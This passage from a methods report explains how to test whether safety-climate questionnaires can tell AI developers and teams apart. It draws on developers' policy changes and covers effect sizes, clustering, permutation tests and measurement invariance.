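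Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. It says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

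Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Williams and Freund also worried about Anthropic's new policy at first, because a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously. They came to see the policy more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and partly because it now has to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

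They discuss the argument that, under Anthropic's old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. If staff felt that pressure, the stricter written rule may have coincided with a worse climate for honest reporting. So the developer with the strictest promise does not necessarily have the best safety climate.

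The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits. Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together.

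These changes don't necessarily alter which developer has the better safety climate, since all four moved in the same direction. But they show that an investigator has to record when a group label applied. Anthropic changed its promise in one day, while its employees and managers stayed the same. Anyone who had surveyed its staff in January 2026 could have repeated the survey in April to check whether the staff's view of the executives had changed with the policy.

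### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges and of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

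The statement weakens the idea that everyone knows which group Anthropic belongs in, but it doesn't put Anthropic below its competitors. The statement's introduction describes "Anthropic and its rivals" as racing towards superintelligence and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. Someone could sign the statement and still expect Anthropic to score higher than Meta, and a known-groups test needs only that expectation. Max Tegmark, for example, signed it and chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first.

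The number of signatures is also poor evidence about what it is like to work at Anthropic. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include AI safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They cannot all mean the same thing by "safe". Some also have ties to xAI, a competitor. Igor Babuschkin co-founded it, and Hendrycks, who runs the organisation behind the statement, was the adviser named at its launch. The criticism may still be right, and the charge about weakened pledges is accurate, but an investigator should not classify Anthropic by the number of its critics.

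Amodei did not answer the statement directly at the listing the next day, but he did address the worry about investors. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. On 30 November, he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Within a year, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause and then paused releases anyway. It would move towards the low group if labelled by its promises, but towards the high group if labelled by its actions.

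### Four alternative labels

An investigator could group developers by something easier to check than founding purpose. The last column of the table matters most, because overlap would make the test as easy to pass as the second contrast in the Swiss home-care study.

| Label | Prediction | How to check it | Overlap with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | Staff expect directors to back safety over profit where the law or a trust allows it | Incorporation papers and stock-market filings | Little with a staff questionnaire; direct with an index that grades company structure |
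| Published release rules | Staff expect executives to stop a launch that breaks the rules | Dated versions of safety policies | Little with questions about managers' behaviour; almost total with a score based on the same policies |
| Share of staff on safety work | Staff see more safety work and more support for it | Company records; job titles are a rough substitute | High if items ask how much safety work people do |
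| Record of delayed releases | Staff expect executives to put safety before the schedule | Announcements, backed by internal records of why each delay happened | Direct with behavioural indicators that count delays |

Legal structure is easy to verify but may have little to do with daily work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with its social mission. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But NPR reports that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises critics' argument that the trust and the board are weak and that fundraising and competition drive decisions more than formal safeguards do.

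Being a public benefit corporation wouldn't separate Anthropic from OpenAI, because OpenAI turned its business into one too in October 2025. xAI gave up that status in 2024, about a year after its launch.

A developer's published safety rules may not be binding in practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, counted xAI among nine developers with conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute later found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a deployment decision, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding. It also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers. An investigator who counts every written rule and one who counts only binding rules could easily put the same company in different groups.

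Just having a policy is an even worse label, since California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. Release rules may also be unfair to companies that let customers download and modify their models. Mistral, a French developer of such models, made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index. It argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers can build in the controls they need.

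The share of staff who work on safety can distort a developer's average score, much as seniority can distort a team's. Suppose that at two developers, alignment staff average 4.4 and everyone else averages 3.8. If alignment staff make up 20% of the first developer and 5% of the second, the overall averages are 3.92 and 3.83. Comparing only product engineers would remove this difference.

The share of staff who work on safety also depends on which jobs count as safety work. A developer could reasonably include the people who secure its computers or remove abusive users, which might double its share. Extreme cases are easier to classify. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

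Delayed releases are the most promising of the four because they show what executives did when safety conflicted with speed. Zohar and Luria's factory questionnaires covered the same kind of conflict. But the reason for each delay matters. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. That interruption is not evidence of Anthropic's priorities, and neither would be a delay caused by a shortage of computer chips.

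A plain count of delayed launches is misleading. Suppose one developer found serious safety problems before ten launches and delayed three of them, while another found problems before two launches and delayed both. The first has more delays, even though the second delayed every launch it had reason to delay. The better measure is the share of launches with known problems that were delayed, but outsiders seldom know how many launches had known problems. That number, like an incident count, also depends on how hard the developer looks for problems, so the investigator needs some independent check on the developer's testing.

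The questionnaire must not ask staff whether the company has delayed a release, because that would only repeat the developer's group label. It could ask whether executives would delay the respondent's own project over an unfinished safety check. Staff may well think of a famous delay when they answer, which is reasonable.

Overlap is hardest to avoid with published indices. The Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators include company structure, safety frameworks and technical safety research, so the score already partly reflects three of the four alternative labels. Outsiders could not remove their effect from the score, because the reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. To validate such an index, an investigator needs to either use a label based on something the index leaves out or rescore the developers without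 the overlapping indicators.

### The same six developers under two labels

The next table sorts the six developers by founding purpose and then by whether METR found conditions for halting development in their published policies in December 2025. SSI was not among the twelve companies with published policies, although it may have private rules.

| Developer | Safety a main founding purpose | Published conditions for halting development, December 2025 | Changes group? |
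|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No; for deployment only | No |

Half of the developers change group when they are sorted by halting conditions instead of founding purpose, which is enough to reverse the result of a test. For example, suppose SSI had a hypothetical climate score of 4.3 and every other developer had 3.5. If the developers were sorted by founding purpose, the "yes" group would average 3.77 and the "no" group 3.5, so the instrument would pass. If they were sorted by halting conditions, the same scores would give the "yes" group an average of 3.5 and the "no" group 3.9, so it would fail.

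The second label was also out of date within months. By July 2026, all four developers in its "yes" group had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, so a study that required an intact pledge would have had no developers in that group.

An investigator could keep only the developers that both labels put in the same group, but that would leave Anthropic and OpenAI in the high group and only xAI in the low group. The investigator then couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from xAI's founding purpose or from something else specific to xAI.

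## Calculating the difference between groups

After choosing the groups and publishing the predictions, an investigator works out how far apart the groups' scores are and whether chance could explain the gap. For example, a hypothetical developer has 400 staff, split into five alignment teams and five product teams of 40 people each. Everyone answers questions about how much priority their own manager gives to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5.

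| Type of team | Average score of each team | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3.7, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Product | 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.8, 4.0 | 3.6 |

### The size of the gap

The gap is 0.4 points, which could be large or small depending on how much individuals differ. The standardised difference, d, takes this into account:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / s

Here s is the groups' common standard deviation. Poldrack (2020), in *Statistical Thinking for the 21st Century*, gives the formula for combining the two groups' standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, when the groups have n₁ and n₂ members:

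s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups, then s is also 0.8, and d is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In Poldrack's table, this is a medium effect, and a large effect starts at 0.8. These labels are general conventions unrelated to safety culture, so it is more useful to look at how much the two groups' scores overlap.

If both sets of scores follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation, the curves cross halfway between the two averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. The overlap consists of the two equal tails beyond that point:

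Overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For d = 0.5, the overlap is 2Φ(−0.25), or about 80%.

A related figure is the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one. The difference between their scores averages d standard deviations and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent scores add. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore Φ(d/√2). For d = 0.5, that is Φ(0.354), or about 64%. Both formulas appear in *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes* (2026), part of the documentation for the statistics package effectsize.

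| d | Gap in points if s = 0.8 | Overlap | Chance that the member of the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 96% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 32% | 92% |

Some published tables give an overlap of 67% for d = 0.5 because they divide the shared area by the total area under the two curves, counting the shared part once. R-bloggers' *Where Cohen went wrong* argues for the 80% figure as more intuitive. Investigators can use either figure as long as they state which it is.

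When d is 0.5, a person's score is a poor guide to which type of team they work on. This is roughly what to expect if alignment teams have a somewhat better climate and managers vary a lot. If d were 2, the averages would be about 4.4 and 2.8, and Cronbach and Meehl's warning about scores that match the groups too closely would apply.

A p-value alone can't distinguish these cases, because it depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gap. With 2,000 independent people in each group, a d of only 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.002, even though 96% of the scores overlap. Linacre points out in *Overlapping Normal Distributions* that in large samples, any difference between averages will count as "statistically significant".

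### Why 400 answers are worth about 82

An investigator who ignored the teams would calculate the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) as 0.8 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.08. The gap of 0.4 is five times that, which gives a p-value below one in a million.

That p-value is far too small because people on the same team give similar answers. They have the same manager and hear the same stories about launches. Once 39 people have described a manager, the fortieth adds much less information than someone from a new team would.

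The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how strong this resemblance is:

ICC = variance between teams / (variance between teams + variance within teams)

In the invented data, the team averages have a variance of 0.08 around the average for their type of team. Some of that variance is due to chance. If scores within a team have a variance of 0.59, averages of 40 scores will have a variance of 0.59/40, or about 0.015, even when the teams are identical. Subtracting this from 0.08 leaves 0.065 as the real variance between teams. The ICC is 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.59), or about 0.10.

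The design effect converts the ICC into a loss of information. For teams of m people, it is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 39 × 0.10 = 4.9

Dividing 400 by 4.9 gives an effective sample size of about 82, meaning the survey provides about as much information as 82 independent people would. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 4.9, rising from 0.08 to 0.18. Surveying more people in each team helps less and less, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of teams divided by the ICC, which here is 10/0.10, or 100 people.

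Even the figure of 82 is a little generous, because it assumes the variance between teams is known, when the investigator has only ten team averages to estimate it from. An ordinary t-test on those averages allows for this uncertainty and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.056, so evidence that looked overwhelming before accounting for teams is now borderline.

An ICC of 0.10 is realistic. Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, analysed answers from 50,513 staff at 331 US hospitals. The average ICC of the survey's items was 0.10 for hospital units and 0.05 for whole hospitals. The average design effect was larger for hospitals (8.04) than for units (3.10) because the analysis included about 150 respondents per hospital but only 22 per unit. Because AI developers are also large groups, a low ICC does not justify ignoring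 the grouping.

Questions about a team's own manager tend to have higher ICCs. The ICC was about .17 in Zohar and Luria's factories and .22 across the 186 workgroups studied by Beus and colleagues. With an ICC of .20, the 400 people in the invented survey would provide only about as much information as 45 independent respondents.

Deilkås and Hofoss (2010), in *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards*, compared several scales of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire using answers from 1,306 clinical staff at one Norwegian hospital. For the safety climate scale, 85.7% of the variance lay between individuals, 9.0% between wards and 5.2% between departments. Wards and departments together accounted for 21% of the variance in views of the unit's management, 7% in views of the hospital's management and only 2% in stress recognition, which measures how far staff accept that stress affects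 their work. At an AI developer, questions about a respondent's own manager should therefore separate teams better than questions about executives. This fits the earlier prediction that two product teams under the same executives would rate the company about equally.

These figures also show that most of the variation in safety climate scores is between individuals, even on scales with questions about the group. Safety climate means shared perceptions, so an investigator should check whether team members agree before treating their average as the team's climate. If half a team answers 2 and the other half answers 5, the average of 3.5 doesn't reflect either half's view.

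The usual measure of agreement, r_wg, compares the variance of a team's answers to an item with the variance that random answering would produce:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance from random answering)

Answers spread evenly across a five-point scale have a variance of 2, so a team whose answers have a variance of 0.6 has an r_wg of 0.70. The version for questionnaires with several items rises steeply with the number of items, and the same moderate agreement on each of 30 items gives about 0.99. Beus and colleagues' 30-item measure had a median of .99 by this standard, which is compatible with a fair amount of disagreement on each question. When they assumed that people lean towards favourable answers, perhaps because they prefer not to criticise their managers, the median was .97.

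Agreement measures how similar ratings are within a team, while the ICC also depends on how much teams differ from each other. If everyone at a developer rated their team's manager a 4, agreement would be excellent, but a known-groups test would have no differences between teams to detect.

The averages of small teams are also unreliable. With an ICC of 0.10, real differences between teams account for about 82% of the variance in the averages of 40-person teams, but only 36% for five-person teams. Many alignment teams are small, so a single team's score may be mostly noise.

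### Too few developers

With so few teams or developers, an exact permutation test is the easiest method to understand. The investigator lists every way of assigning the group labels and counts how many would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the observed one. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, every assignment is equally likely, so the p-value is the share of assignments that produce a gap at least that large.

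There are 252 ways to pick five "alignment" teams out of ten. In the invented data, 11 of them give a gap of at least 0.4 in the predicted direction, so the one-sided p-value is 11/252, or about 0.04. The investigator has to shuffle whole teams, because shuffling the 400 individuals would treat them as independent again.

Sorting the six real developers by founding purpose gave two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six. If the safety group had the three highest scores, only one of those 20 assignments would give a gap that large, so the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible. If just one developer were out of place, the p-value would be at least 0.10.

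Surveying more staff would not change this limit. With 10,000 respondents at each developer, each average would be more precise, but there would still be only six averages. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) explains, for a similar test in economics, that the number of possible comparisons determines the smallest p-value the test can produce.

| Groups compared | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
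|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 against 2 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 against 6 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

Grouping the same six developers by whether they had published conditions for halting development gave groups of four and two, too small for any difference to reach the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Keeping only the developers that both labels put in the same group leaves groups of two and one, which chance alone would separate perfectly a third of the time.

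These p-values are one-sided, so they are valid only if the investigator predicted the direction of the difference in advance. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026), which compares the effects of policies across states, counts gaps in either direction. Counting both ways doubles the minimum p-value for three developers against three to 0.10, because swapping the two groups produces an equally large gap in the opposite direction.

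In a real example from medicine, the TRIGGER trial compared two blood transfusion policies in 936 patients at six hospitals, three for each policy. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) reports several analyses of its data. Patients under the more restrictive policy received 0.7 fewer units of blood on average. The p-value for this difference was below 0.001 when the analysis ignored which hospital each patient was in, and 0.12 when it compared the six hospital averages. The ICC was only 0.01, a tenth of the figure in the invented survey.

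More sophisticated software can still produce too many false positives when there are few groups. In simulations with six groups and no real effect, Kahan and colleagues found that generalised estimating equations, a common method, produced a false positive 18.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Mixed-effects models did so more than 8% of the time. Both methods worked properly with corrections for small samples.

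The problem remains even if only one of the two groups is small. A developer might have one alignment team and a hundred product teams. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated comparisons of one unit with 100 others when there was no real difference between the groups, and a standard test gave a significant result 84% of the time. One alignment team gives no information about how much alignment teams vary, and the test effectively treats that variation as zero. With five units against 100, the false positive rate was still 15%.

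Methods that avoid these false positives often miss real differences. *Cluster randomized trials with a small number of clusters* found that such methods detected a real effect less than half the time in some scenarios with fewer than 20 groups. This weakens Cronbach and Meehl's rule that a failure counts heavily against a test. If a valid questionnaire would pass only half the time, a failure can at most halve the odds that it is valid.

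A permutation test also can't show why two groups differ. Even a tiny p-value would rule out only chance, and the three developers founded around safety may differ from the others in size, age or pay, since founding purpose wasn't assigned at random.

### Testing a predicted order

An investigator with only a few teams or developers can learn more from them by making a more detailed prediction. Suppose company records show that the managers of only two of the five product teams had delayed a launch because a safety check was unfinished. The investigator could predict that alignment teams will score highest, those two product teams next, and the other three lowest.

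The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks such an order by comparing every pair of teams from different groups and counting how often the team predicted to score higher does, with ties counted as half. If the careful managers' teams are the ones that scored 3.8 and 4.0, the prediction is right in 27 of 31 comparisons. There are 2,520 ways to assign the three labels to the ten teams, and 26 of them give a count of 27 or more, so the p-value is about 0.01. The simpler comparison of alignment teams with product teams gave a p-value of 0.04.

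But the separate steps need checking too. Alignment teams scored higher than careful product teams in only 6 of 10 comparisons, barely better than chance, while both groups scored higher than the remaining product teams in every comparison. The clear division is therefore between the three remaining product teams and everyone else, which supports a theory about managers better than one about alignment work.

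Predicting a full ranking would help even more with developers. Six developers can be ranked in 720 orders, so a correct prediction of the whole order would have a p-value of about 0.001. Even with two of the 15 pairs reversed, the p-value would be 20/720, or about 0.03. But it is hard to find a theory that justifies the full ranking. Founding documents might justify ranking Anthropic above Meta, but they give no obvious reason to rank Meta above or below xAI.

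*Procedures for Assessing the Validities of Tests Using the "Known-Groups" Method* (Hattie and Cooksey, 1984) proposes a way to assess how well a test separates groups using only the groups' means. This is useful because published studies often report means without the individual answers. A similar, simple check is to count how often the published means fall in the predicted order. Four groups can be ranked in 24 orders, so a single study that matched the predicted order would have a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. Two independent studies would both match it by chance once in 576 times.

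A reader can therefore combine several small studies that wouldn't be convincing individually. However, averages alone don't show how much the groups' scores overlap. Four groups that average 3.61, 3.60, 3.59 and 3.58 are in order, but nobody could use the instrument to tell them apart. The calculation is also misleading if researchers tend not to publish studies in which the groups scored in the wrong order.

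### Extreme groups make an instrument look better

Investigators tend to pick groups that should differ a lot, as Thurstone and Chave did with divinity students. This makes it easier to detect whether an instrument works at all, but it exaggerates how well the instrument will separate ordinary teams.

Comparing extreme groups can make a questionnaire look better at telling teams apart than it usually is. Suppose its team scores correlate 0.5 with the teams' true safety climates, and both are normally distributed. If an investigator could identify the 10% of teams with the best true climates and the 10% with the worst, d between the two groups would be about 2, and a random team from the top group would outscore one from the bottom group 92% of the time. But the questionnaire would correctly order two teams picked at random from the whole range only 67% of the time. If their true climates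 were half a standard deviation apart, it would do so 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The questionnaire is the same in these comparisons, but leaving out the middle 80% of teams removed all the difficult cases. The same problem would arise if someone validated an instrument on the most careful developer and the most reckless one, then used it to rank two developers that were much more alike. An instrument that can't separate the extremes is useless, but the people who use the scores will mostly care about closer comparisons. An investigator should therefore include ordinary teams in the study and report how well the instrument separates them.

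### What to report

The most important number is d, with a confidence interval that accounts for the grouping of respondents into teams. In the invented survey, the gap of 0.4 points has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.81, calculated from the ten team averages. Dividing by 0.8 gives a d of 0.5, with an interval of about −0.02 to 1.02. An investigator who had predicted a gap of at least 0.3 points could report that the estimate met the prediction, but would have to add that the data are also compatible with no gap. Ignoring the grouping would have given a misleadingly narrow interval for d, from 0.30 to 0.70.

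It helps to report the overlap between the groups' score distributions alongside d, because overlap is easier to picture. The estimated overlap is 80%, but the interval for d is compatible with anything from about 61% to complete overlap.

Both figures should be reported with their level of analysis. The d of 0.5 describes individuals. Team averages vary much less than individual scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the same gap of 0.4 gives a d of 1.4 between teams. A random alignment team then outscores a random product team about 84% of the time, while a random alignment employee outscores a random product employee only 64% of the time. The team-level figures are the ones needed to compare teams, but quoting a d of 1.4 without explaining that it refers to teams would make the instrument look almost three times as sensitive to differences between people as it is. The report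 should also give the ICC, the agreement within teams, the number of teams and the number of respondents in each.

Finally, the investigator should list every prediction made in advance, including the ones that failed. Suppose the investigator predicted a gap of no more than 0.2 points on access to the anonymous reporting channel, but the alignment teams also scored 0.4 points higher there. A reader who saw only the successful prediction about managers would miss this sign that the questionnaire partly measures morale. Even a complete set of results can be misleading if teams are mislabelled, which usually shrinks the gap, or if people with the same view answer differently in the two groups.

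## Whether answers mean the same thing in each group

An alignment researcher and a product engineer can think equally well of their managers and still give different survey answers. A known-groups test could then show a false difference between their groups or hide a real one. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) notes that researchers who compare groups often just assume that an instrument works the same way in each. This property, called measurement invariance, means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers whichever group they belong to.

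### Three levels of comparability

The standard check treats each answer as a fixed part plus a part that depends on what the respondent thinks of the climate:

expected answer = intercept + loading × view

A view of 0 is an average opinion of the climate, and a view of 1 is one standard deviation more favourable. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept as the answer to expect from someone with an average view, and the loading as the effect of the view on the answer. If the item "My manager would miss a deadline rather than skip a safety check" has an intercept of 3.6 and a loading of 0.6 for product engineers, those with a view of 0 will answer 3.6 on average, and those with a view of 1 will answer 4.2.

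The investigator first checks whether answers follow the same pattern in both groups, as they must for scores to be comparable (configural invariance). Suppose product engineers' answers about deadlines and about computing power for safety research rise and fall together, while alignment researchers' answers on the two topics are unrelated. A single score covering both topics would then reflect one opinion among the engineers but combine two among the researchers, so comparing the groups' scores would be meaningless.

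If the pattern matches, the next requirement is equal loadings (metric invariance). Suppose the item's loading is 0.6 for product engineers but only 0.3 for alignment researchers, with an intercept of 3.6 for both. When both groups have a view of 1, the engineers average 4.2 and the researchers 3.9. When both have a view of −1, the engineers average 3.0 and the researchers 3.3. Which group scores higher therefore depends on whether their shared view is positive or negative. With equal loadings, a one-unit change in view changes the item score by the same amount in each group, so an investigator can compare relationships, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains. For example, the investigator could examine whether a better climate goes with more reported concerns on both teams.

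Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts (scalar invariance). Suppose both groups have a view of 0.5 and a loading of 0.6, but the intercept is 3.6 for product engineers and 3.2 for alignment researchers, who expect more before they will agree that a manager is careful:

Product: 3.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.9

Alignment: 3.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.5

The 0.4-point gap comes entirely from the intercepts. It is as large as the gap in the invented survey of 400 staff, where the alignment teams scored higher. If those alignment researchers had also answered 0.4 points too harshly, the real gap would have been 0.8 points.

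The investigator tests each level by fitting the model twice, once with the loadings (or intercepts) free to differ between groups and once with them forced to be equal. If the model fits clearly worse when they are forced to be equal, the measure fails at that level. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allows a drop of 0.010 in the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, but notes that there is no consensus on the best index or cut-off.

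A more basic problem is that the test can only detect items that behave differently from the other items. If alignment researchers answered every item 0.4 points too harshly, and every loading was 0.6, their answers would look like those of people whose view of the climate was 0.67 standard deviations (0.4/0.6) worse. A model with equal intercepts would fit perfectly, so the groups would pass the test even though the gap was an artefact.

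When only some items work differently across groups, the investigator can let those items differ and compare the groups using the rest, known as anchor items. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) takes this approach because full equality of intercepts is often unrealistic. But the investigator has to decide which items are the anchors. If alignment staff score 0.4 higher than product staff on four items and the same on the other four, the investigator can't tell from the statistics alone which four are distorted.

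### Two analyses of a chemical company

*The measurement equivalence of a safety climate measure across five faultlines* (Xu, Payne and Bergman, 2018) tested all three levels on 8,790 employees and contractors of a multinational chemical company, at 76 sites in 19 countries. Respondents answered seven items adapted from Zohar and Luria's factory questionnaires. The researchers grouped the respondents in five different ways and used models that allowed for people at the same site giving similar answers.

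| Division of staff | Same pattern | Same loadings | Same intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National culture (six contrasts, such as individualist and collectivist countries) | No | No | No |
| Language of the survey (seven) | Yes | No | No |
| Rank (managers, supervisors and subordinates) | Yes | No | No |
| Workplace (plant and research laboratory) | Yes | No | No |
| Employment (company staff and two kinds of contractor) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

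Only the last division, between the company's own staff and contractors, passed, and it failed when Xu and colleagues did not account for sites in their models. By this standard, nobody should compare the average scores of the company's managers with those of its front-line workers, or those of its laboratories with those of its plants.

Some of these conclusions were close. For rank and workplace, two of the three statistical criteria supported equal loadings, but Xu and colleagues rejected them because of a significance test, which is a weak reason in a sample of thousands. The case against equal intercepts is stronger, because all three criteria in the paper's results count against them for language, rank and workplace. The culture result is the roughest, because Xu and colleagues gave everyone in a country the same cultural label, and five of the countries had 13 respondents or fewer.

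The split between plant and laboratory is the study's closest parallel to the one between product and alignment teams. One likely reason for the plant-laboratory split is that "My supervisor insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable" means more to plant workers, who wear more of it. More worryingly, the item on whether site management stays strict about safety "even when work falls behind schedule" did not work equally across ranks or between plants and laboratories. Questions about safety and deadlines are the best available for AI developers, but they too need to be checked for whether answers mean the same thing in each group.

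In *Perceptual equivalence of psychological climates within groups*, Beus, Jarrett and colleagues (2012) asked whether people who agree on a climate score also agree on what they are scoring. They give the example of two workers who rate their organisation as equally fair but mean different things by it. One calls it fair because it explains its decisions in full, and the other because it delivers them kindly.

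Beus and colleagues studied a chemical company that had grown by mergers. They compared staff from two absorbed companies, direct hires and contractors, and also compared front-line workers with their superiors. Agreement was at least .93 in every analysis, above the usual threshold of .70, although having 12 items inflates that figure. Yet 8 of 12 tests for equal loadings failed. Among direct hires, front-line workers and superiors seemed to understand the items in the same way, but within each absorbed company they did not seem to.

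The figure of 8 failures out of 12 probably overstates the problem. Beus and colleagues also relied on a significance test. In five of the eight failures, each with more than 1,400 people, forcing the loadings to be equal lowered the comparative fit index by only 0.001 to 0.004, so those five would pass under the 0.010 rule. The other three were comparisons within single sites. The index fell by 0.011 to 0.014 in those, but the model had already fitted the sites poorly. Both papers describe a survey sent to 20,260 people in 19 countries with a 43% response rate, so they almost certainly analysed the same survey and are not independent evidence.

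The finding about mergers still matters for AI developers, because many of their employees used to work for other AI developers and Google DeepMind was formed by a merger. Someone who learned what "safety comes first" means at one company may answer by that standard at the next. Investigators could record where people worked before and also test whether answers mean the same thing across former employers.

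Groups will often be too small to test whether answers mean the same thing in each. Xu and colleagues treat more than 200 people per group as adequate, and many alignment teams have a small fraction of that. Pooling alignment staff from several developers would make a larger group, but it would require assuming that the items mean the same thing at every developer.

### What "safety" means to different teams

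The largest differences may come from the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on what the field covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any effort to prevent harm from AI. They observe, however, that people in the field often speak as if it were about catastrophes caused by future systems, and that these people treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

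People who build products, by contrast, seem to associate AI safety with concrete failures. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models and asked about their "considerations regarding AI safety". They talked about made-up facts, leaks of private data, offensive output and unreliable software. The interviewees were not employees of frontier developers. Some of them did raise larger dangers, such as superintelligence, and the interviewers steered them back to concrete failures. But the examples Gao and colleagues quote came at the beginning of the interviews, so the steering probably doesn't explain them.

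One company can use the word "safety" in both senses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* discusses risks that range from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment should not count as part of safety. An engineer who agreed might honestly say that an alignment team does no safety work.

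Suppose everyone at a developer would rate its handling of offensive output at 4.2 and its preparation for catastrophe at 3.0. When asked whether "safety has a high priority at this company", product engineers think of the content filters and answer 4.2, while alignment researchers think of catastrophe and answer 3.0. The two groups differ by 1.2 points, which is a very large gap, even though they agree about how well the company handles each kind of safety.

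*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and its results hint that safety researchers and industry staff may have different things in mind when asked about "safety work". Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. On whether "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", the averages were 2.14 and 1.86, so industry staff, if anything, viewed safety work more favourably. They may have been thinking of a different kind of work, but they may also value precautions against a danger they consider exaggerated. The data are also thin, since only 10% of the people invited took part and the safety researchers' averages are all consistent with seven respondents.

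### Rewriting an item around an event

The best remedy is to take the word out and describe something that could happen. Gao and colleagues did this in the second part of their study, where 86 practitioners rated specific failures and never had to interpret "AI safety". For a climate questionnaire, the event should force a choice between safety and something else the company wants. "Safety has a high priority at this company" could become:

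*A week before its announced release, a new model fails a required test: it can break into a well-protected computer network without help. What would executives here most probably do?*

1. Release it on time and change nothing.
2. Release it on time and promise a fix.
3. Release it on time with the dangerous ability blocked, without repeating the test.
4. Delay it until there is a fix, without repeating the test.
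5. Delay it until it passes the test.

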